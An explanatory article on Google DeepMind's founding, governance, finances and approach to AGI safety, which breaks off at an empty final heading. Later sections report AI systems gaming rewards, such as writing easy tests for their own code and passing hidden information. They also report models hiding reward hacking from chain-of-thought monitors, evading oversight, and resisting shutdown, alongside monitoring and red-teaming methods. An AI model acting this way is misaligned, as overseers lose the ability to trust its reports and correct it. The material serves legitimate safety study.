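# Google DeepMind: history, governance and approach to AGI safety

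## What is Google DeepMind, and who controls it?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, the American company that owns Google. It is based in London and has research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. It had about 6,000 staff in 2025. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, an AI laboratory in California. Most people know its work through Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name, while scientists are more likely to know AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

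The laboratory's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The strongest Gemini versions are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend.

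DeepMind's founders worried early about whom AI developers would answer to, a question that remains even if their systems are perfectly aligned. They sold the company to Google on conditions meant to limit what Google could do with their technology, then negotiated for years for legal independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, and DeepMind has moved closer to Google since then. Hassabis, who had run DeepMind from the start, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026.

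### Founding and sale

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He met Legg, who had written his thesis on machine superintelligence, at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. Suleyman came from social policy work. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis described the aim as "solving intelligence—and then using it to solve everything else". In practice, that meant building a single system that could learn almost any task, while most AI companies of the time built a separate program for each problem.

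DeepMind's plan had no product and no date for one, so the company needed patient investors. Its backers included Peter Thiel, the venture firm Founders Fund, Elon Musk, entrepreneur Scott Banister and Horizons Ventures, the fund of Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was already worried about the dangers of advanced AI, invested early and advised the company. Musk later said he had invested mainly to keep an eye on the technology.

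DeepMind's funding did not cover the high cost of researchers and computing power, and by 2013 it was looking for a rich owner. Facebook, Google and Musk all pursued it. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Journalists reported prices between $400 million and $650 million, and Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) puts the price at £400 million. Hassabis told Fortune that he had turned down a higher offer from Facebook, now called Meta.

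The terms partly explain that choice. The founders wanted an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and they wanted Google to keep it from being used by the military. Nobody has published the contract, but Time magazine reported in 2024 that Google had promised that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. (Google has since dropped its own broader pledge against weapons work.) In 2019 the magazine 1843, a sister publication of The Economist, reported that there was a signed "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement". Under it, the ethics board would reportedly control any AGI that DeepMind built, and Google's management could not simply take it over.

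Evidence that the board worked is much harder to find. Google and DeepMind declined for years to say who sat on it. The best-known account of a meeting concerns one in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson reports that Musk left convinced that the exercise was a sham. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google later that year. Still, neither company has pointed to a project that the board stopped or changed. DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society in October 2017, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its advisers, but the unit had no authority over Google's products.

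### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a different legal structure, apparently because they recognized that an ethics board inside a company lasts only as long as the company wants it to. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the managers proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's story, recounts in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that the founders called the structure they wanted a "global interest company". They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

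Google reportedly refused because Alphabet had already spent heavily on DeepMind and was still paying its bills, so letting it go made little commercial sense. Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work instead, and Singh writes that it was staffed mostly with Google executives. This was nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for in 2014, which was a body that could restrain Google.

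By then one of the three founders had left DeepMind. Suleyman, whose health projects had drawn criticism over the handling of NHS patient records, announced in December 2019 that he was moving to a policy job at Google. He now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business.

### Who pays

DeepMind's accounts help show why the founders had so little to bargain with. Like other British companies, DeepMind Technologies Limited files accounts every year. The table gives its turnover and profit or loss for the years in which the change in these figures is clearest.

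| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million loss |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million loss |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million loss |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | £43.8 million profit |
| 2023 | £1,526.9 million | £112.9 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325.4 million | £173.9 million profit |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019. Pay was the main cost. Staff expenses nearly doubled in 2018, to £398 million, according to BNN Bloomberg. DeepMind also owed £1.04 billion due in 2019, including an £883 million loan from its owner. That loan had grown to £1.1 billion when Google's Irish subsidiary waived both the repayment and the interest, Bloomberg reported.

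DeepMind's first profit, in 2020, almost certainly did not come from a commercial breakthrough. Turnover rose by £561 million that year, which more than covers the swing from loss to profit. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that the company gave no specific reason for the rise, and passed on a suggestion of creative accounting. The later accounts suggest a more ordinary explanation. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes its business as research and development for other Alphabet companies, and explains that the fees it charges them include a margin. DeepMind will therefore report a profit as long as Alphabet agrees to cover its costs plus a margin. In 2024 its profit rose by £61 million even though turnover fell by £202 million.

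All of the £1.33 billion DeepMind took in that year came from other Alphabet companies. Google LLC, through which Alphabet owns DeepMind, gave written assurances that it would support DeepMind for at least another twelve months, and the directors relied on those assurances when they treated the company as a going concern. DeepMind's balance sheet still includes a capital contribution of £1.11 billion, about the size of the loan that Google waived.

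The same filing lists two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. In a statement on *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, which Alphabet publishes on its website, the directors write that other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce. Managers report on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board, which shares the information with DeepMind's directors. If Google made the British company independent, the company would have no staff of its own and no customer except its former parent.

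These accounts cover only the British company, so they leave out the Californian half of the laboratory and most of the cost of training large models. Google has pledged capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI plans, more than a hundred times DeepMind's 2024 turnover. In 2014 the founders needed someone to pay salaries, but a laboratory that wants to train frontier models now also needs data centres that only a handful of companies can afford.

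### From games to Gemini

DeepMind made its name with programs that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its 2013 system for Atari video games received only the screen pixels, had no built-in knowledge of the rules, and learned to beat human players at several games. AlphaGo learned from records of human games of Go and then by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone. DeepMind then turned to biology, where AlphaFold won an international contest in protein structure prediction in 2018, reached an accuracy comparable with laboratory methods in 2020, and by 2022 had produced structures for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Language models were a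 smaller part of DeepMind's work, though it had built some, including Chinchilla and the chatbot Sparrow, by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT's release changed what Google wanted from its researchers. Google merged DeepMind with Brain in April 2023, and the combined laboratory released Gemini 1.0 that December. Gemini 1.5 followed in early 2024 and Gemini 2.0 at the end of that year. Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, but Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June 2026 target by months. Gemini 4 was still unreleased in August 2026, when Hassabis named it in a note to staff about progress with new models.

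Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, presented the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Hassabis became head of a much larger laboratory, with Brain's researchers and a claim on Google's computing power. In return, he took on responsibility for a flagship product in a commercial race, though two years earlier he had been asking for a semi-independent research institute.

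The two groups kept working on separate continents after the merger, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. People familiar with the matter said that this complicated decisions and frustrated researchers on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Who is in charge now

On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran who founded its deep learning team and had been its chief technology officer, took over the laboratory's daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Google DeepMind no longer has a chief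 executive of its own.

Hassabis presented the move as his choice. He wrote to staff that he had worked towards AGI all his life and that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He wanted time for larger questions, and in a public post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he named long-term strategy, scientific breakthroughs and his work at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In his memo, by contrast, Kavukcuoglu focused mainly on the Gemini roadmap and told staff that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

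Both accounts can be true, but the timing suggests commercial pressure too. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported that the Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users, so demand was strong. But OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead in developing the most advanced models, and Google was struggling to keep the people who could close the gap.

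Several of the best-known researchers had left or were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and Jumper went to Anthropic. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in the London office, had left earlier in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, announced he was leaving on the same day as Hassabis's change of role. He was starting Discovery Loop, a company to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. According to The Straits Times, Kavukcuoglu is the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at Google.

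Dean's new company is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. He told the New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom, but Google, which already owned the lab, refused. Five years later, Google became a founding investor in Dean's company.

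Most of the people who direct Gemini are now in California. Kavukcuoglu moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View in 2026, as did Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding effort. Hassabis is staying in London, which Google calls an important hub for its AI work and where it has just opened a new office. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is also in California. In June he described himself as deeply involved with the model and said of Kavukcuoglu, "I poke and prod him and the team."

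Brin's interest carries more weight than an ordinary board member's would. He and Google's co-founder, Larry Page, hold a special class of Alphabet shares with ten votes each, which has long given them just over half of all shareholder votes. In the formal chain of control over Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, Pichai to Alphabet's board, and the board to shareholders, among whom Page and Brin can outvote everyone else. Hassabis's place in this chain is less clear. According to press reports, the announcement gave him subjects to work on but no stated power over what the laboratory builds or releases.

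### The internal review bodies

Two councils within that chain review the laboratory's work for safety. Google DeepMind described them in an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published statement of how it intends to develop AI. Legg, who stayed on as chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures.

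The post mentions evaluating and recommending, but no power to stop a project. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks from its most capable models, gives corporate governance bodies a say in some releases. The leaders Google DeepMind named are all its own executives, and it has not published a full list of members for either council. It doesn't release minutes or votes, and it has not disclosed whether either council has ever delayed or blocked a model. Google has also not explained who would decide if a council objected to a release but Kavukcuoglu, whose job is to deliver Gemini on schedule, wanted to go ahead.

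## How does Google DeepMind propose to make AGI safe?

Google DeepMind published its fullest answer in April 2025, alongside the post that described its two review councils. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the laboratory means to avoid "severe harm", which it defines as incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, wrote the paper with 29 co-authors, including Legg. They call it a roadmap, with many research problems still open.

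Google DeepMind thinks developers of most technologies should release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That approach fails when the first accident could be catastrophic. Google DeepMind compares this situation to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. But acting early means safety researchers have to work from little evidence, and some of what they build may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

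### What the plan assumes

Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to keep coming from today's AI methods, and they see nothing in those methods that would stop progress at human level. People will therefore have to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task, which is why much of the plan uses AI to check AI. The team also finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that engineers can quickly add to existing training over research that could provide stronger guarantees but may come too late.

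Google DeepMind plans for Level 4 on a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at the company proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The scale grades how well a system performs and, separately, whether it does so in one field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 at Level 1 for general ability.

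| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Legg's well-known forecast is for a less demanding "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still puts the chance of it by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. Hassabis now gives a similar date of 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), which reports on an interview with him.

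One complaint is that AGI is too vague an idea to plan for, and the events of that month support it. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg called such declarations premature. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. OpenAI's definition requires only that a system can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Legg doubts that Astra meets even that. A 50% forecast of AGI is hard to score when the people building these systems can't agree on whether it already exists.

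This problem affects the safety plan less than the forecast, because Shah and colleagues tie their precautions to particular capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and use Level 4 mainly to give readers a concrete system to picture. Their term "severe harm" is looser. They deliberately set no threshold for it and write that society should decide, but Google has to judge before each release whether a risk is serious enough to act on.

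The approach depends heavily on an assumption of continuity. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, testing a method on today's models should teach them something about the next ones, and they can leave the risks of superintelligence for later.

Google DeepMind doesn't assume that AI progress will be smooth over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, ten years' worth of effort could go into a single year. Progress could still be smooth relative to effort, but people would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem and respond. Google DeepMind proposes handing more of the safety work to AI too, which helps only if people can already trust that AI.

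The plan has little to offer if capability does jump. Shah and colleagues concede that a single leap from chatbots to AI that makes all human labour obsolete would very likely bring a major problem that nobody had foreseen. Shah seems comfortable with that limit. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he stressed that he was speaking only for himself. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*, he explains that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead and is not trying to solve the alignment of superintelligence in advance. On Legg's odds, AGI could easily arrive within that window, but whatever AGI goes on to build may come later.

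### Four kinds of risk

The plan sorts risks by who or what is at fault, because that determines which remedies might work.

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong.
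- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it. An AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to cover scheming, but also biases that a model has absorbed like an instinct and cases where training has convinced a model that a harmful action is right.

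Google DeepMind gives technical plans only for misuse and misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary behind them, so the company expects ordinary engineering to handle most of the danger through testing, gradual release, automatic checks on the system's actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Structural risks need new norms and institutions, which a single developer can't create.

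That last argument is reasonable, but it leaves out a risk that Google helps to produce. Shah and colleagues warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and that an attacker blocked by one company can switch to a less careful company's model. They consider governance at least as important as the technical work. As one of the leading competitors, Google has more influence over that race than a research team does.

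### Keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers

The plan to prevent misuse starts with threat modelling, in which experts work out who might do severe harm with a model, what they would need from it and how much damage could follow. Testers then build tasks that approximate the dangerous capability and try hard to get the model to score well on them. A low score supports an "inability" argument, meaning that the model could not help cause severe harm even without safeguards. The laboratory also sets capability thresholds in advance and forecasts when models will reach them, so that safeguards can be ready in time.

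Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Shah and colleagues would ideally delete the dangerous knowledge, but they report that nobody has found a dependable way to do this and that deletion may damage useful abilities. They therefore add protection outside the model. Classifiers monitor for suspicious use, and the company can limit risky capabilities to vetted customers.

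Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can strip out the safeguards. Google would therefore limit how many people can access the weights on their own. It also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching flaws in critical software before attackers find them.

Finally, a red team tries to break the safeguards. Real attackers may put in far more effort than any internal team, so Shah and colleagues would give the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who built the defences. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This part of the plan is the closest to established practice in computer security. Its main gap, which the team acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to estimate overall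 risk from a red team's measurements of how hard a safeguard is to break.

### Training an aligned model

Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain have studied misalignment for a decade. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied safe interruptibility, which means designing agents that do not learn to resist being switched off. That year researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned broad worries about AI into problems that people could study in existing systems. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed reward modeling, in which a separate model learns from human feedback what people want and its judgements become the training signal. Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind collected cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but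 not as intended. In one case, a robot arm earned reward for raising the bottom face of a red block, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In 2022 Shah and colleagues showed that a system can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, which is called goal misgeneralization. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, then kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with a guide who went in the wrong order.

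The 2025 plan proposes a remedy for each of these failures. Amplified oversight is meant to improve the feedback by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well unaided. Robust training is meant to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them, both before and after release.

Debate is the best-known form of amplified oversight. Two copies of a model take turns arguing for different answers to a question, and each can attack the other's claims. A weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which would earn the reward in training. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy even when the judge could not have found the lie alone.

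Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Weaker language models judged stronger ones on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, and with a judge model answering alone.

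Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. It also beat the unaided judge on reading comprehension, where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters made judges only modestly more accurate.

These are weak results for a method that has to keep working as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. The clearest gain came where the judge lacked a document and a debater could quote the relevant passage. People judging Level 4 AI would be worse off, because they would lack the skill to follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues also prompted their models to debate rather than training them to win, so the experiment could not show whether training on debate makes a model more honest or just more persuasive.

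Better judgement of single answers doesn't stop a model from cheating over several steps, each of which looks harmless. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in January 2025 with MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the whole stream of later rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later ones, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA cuts off everything after the present step and substitutes an overseer's opinion:

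r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's approval, given at the time of the step and based on how useful the step looks for the future. The overseer thinks ahead, and the model has no incentive to do so beyond what the overseer approves.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a model that first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Under ordinary training, that reward also reinforces the tests the model wrote, so it learns to write poor tests that its code can easily pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on whether the overseer approves of them as tests, not on whether the program later passes them, so the model has no incentive to make them easy.

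In the experiment, the model trained in the ordinary way collected increasing reward while its code got worse by an independent measure of correctness. The MONA model avoided this, although it earned less of the observed reward. The same pattern appeared in a loan-review task, where ordinary training taught a model to pass itself hidden information about applicants, and in a simple grid world, where an agent learned to block a camera.

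MONA reduces performance because the model can only learn long plans that its overseer recognises as good. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and an overseer who shared their view would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. A company in close competition with others may not want to give up strategies like that. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it still needs an overseer who can tell good work from bad.

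### Limiting harm if training fails

Shah and colleagues expect their efforts to align a model to leave some gaps, so they also plan for a model that is misaligned. They would treat it like an employee who might be working against the company. It would get only the access its task requires, and other systems would log and check its actions. A monitor that needs little compute would read everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one that needs more. The monitors may be AI models with the same flaws, so anyone arguing for this arrangement has to show that they wouldn't cover for the model they watch.

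Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make such checks far more reliable. A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite this list as a short combination of features, each ideally matching an idea a person would recognise. Google DeepMind invested heavily in the technique and in 2024 released hundreds of these autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

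In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simpler technique was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, using weights learned from labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features fell furthest behind on these unfamiliar prompts, where understanding the model's real concepts should have helped most. The team therefore made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still considered them useful for exploration, since a probe can find only what researchers have already thought to look for.

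*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider change. The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks concrete problems on the way to AGI where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures its progress by experiment. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but it makes one part of the 2025 plan look more remote. Shah and colleagues had hoped that interpretability might one day let developers certify a model as safe by understanding it, a prospect they already considered distant.

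### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Developers can inspect current models more easily because reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that monitors could read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but that the opportunity may be fragile. Legg and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind signed the paper, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah and colleagues had already pointed out that monitoring could fail if developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

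Google has since measured the effect in a small training run, "not part of any production model", that put pressure on the model's written thoughts. The analysis, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

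If those solution features fairly indicate how many shortcuts the model took, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure was the cause. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but the change was in the direction Shah and colleagues had predicted.

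Shah and Dragan had argued for protecting this window a month earlier in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view. According to 凤凰网, they saw a worrying decline in transparency in GPT-6 Astra. They argued that developers can keep building more capable models if they design transparency in from the start, but that competition weakens the incentive to do so and regulation could help. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

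Google's models have a related weakness. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all other current models on a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought, and that Gemini models generally have more of this ability than OpenAI's. A model with that control could, in principle, leave incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. Google therefore faces the problem as much as OpenAI does, though the score doesn't show that Gemini actually hides such thoughts.

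It is unclear whether these methods will keep working as models improve, and the recent evidence on readable reasoning is discouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are imperfect, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If OpenAI is right, developers could avoid every known training mistake and still lose much of their ability to monitor models'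 reasoning as the models improve.

Training may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's eventual output, without using a monitor's verdicts. This stage improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers would still need a way to tell whether the repair had worked on a model capable of deceiving them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them.

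## How does Google decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

Google follows its Frontier Safety Framework for its most capable models. The framework lists in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and Google tests each new model for them. If a model has one, Google may release it only after adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk acceptable. Google has to make these decisions several times a year, so it can't wait for researchers to agree on how to measure the risks.

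*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0 in May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA's AI policy database. In version 2.0, released in February 2025, Google added measures against models that might deceive people into giving up control, which Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described as a theoretical problem. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that version 3.0, released that September, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more oversight of models used inside the company. Version 3.0's thresholds for misalignment were only illustrative, and it had no rule for deciding whether the misalignment risk was acceptable.

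The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Google added a rule for misalignment, created a lower tier of thresholds and raised the level of security it recommends for models that people could misuse.

### The thresholds

The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) are lower and cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Uplift" is the help a model gives compared with having no generative AI.

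| Threshold | What the model does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (CCL) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift (CCL) | Helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
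| AI research acceleration (CCL) | Has sped up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| AI research automation (CCL) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None given |
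| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control | None given |

The security levels describe how well a company protects a model's weights from theft and tampering. They follow a scale from the American research organisation RAND, except for level 2+, which Google added. Level 2+ builds on RAND's level 2 with defences such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 may include controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further.

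Google acknowledges that governments might want to steal a model that is very good at cyber attacks. It still recommends only security level 2+, because defenders can use automation too and stronger security would slow innovation. This is risky, because state hackers are the attackers that level 2+ is least designed to stop.

### From testing to a decision

Google divides its process into five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance. In the first step, Google identified the areas in the table and specific scenarios for how harm might occur in each. It keeps looking for other areas to add.

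In the inherent risk assessment, Google estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. It completes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Testers run "early warning evaluations" built around the harm scenarios, and try to give the model the tools and computing time that others might later add. A newer version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the risk.

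Models can improve quickly between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model that crosses the threshold might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is and prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google change a threshold after a model has crossed it.

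Mitigation includes security for the model's weights and what Google calls deployment mitigations. For misuse, the deployment mitigations largely follow the 2025 plan, with refusal training, monitoring and checks on users. In the residual risk assessment, Google tests how well the mitigations work and considers how widely it plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case. In the final step, risk acceptance, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is low enough.

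Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, because it considers its background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by staff. For the AI research CCLs and the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google must also find the risk acceptable before high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage without leaving the company. Its example of an extra safeguard is monitoring the model's chain of thought, which works only while that written reasoning remains informative.

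Google may continue developing a model without any of these deployment safeguards, but it must still judge that the weights are secure enough, even if nobody outside the company will use the model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

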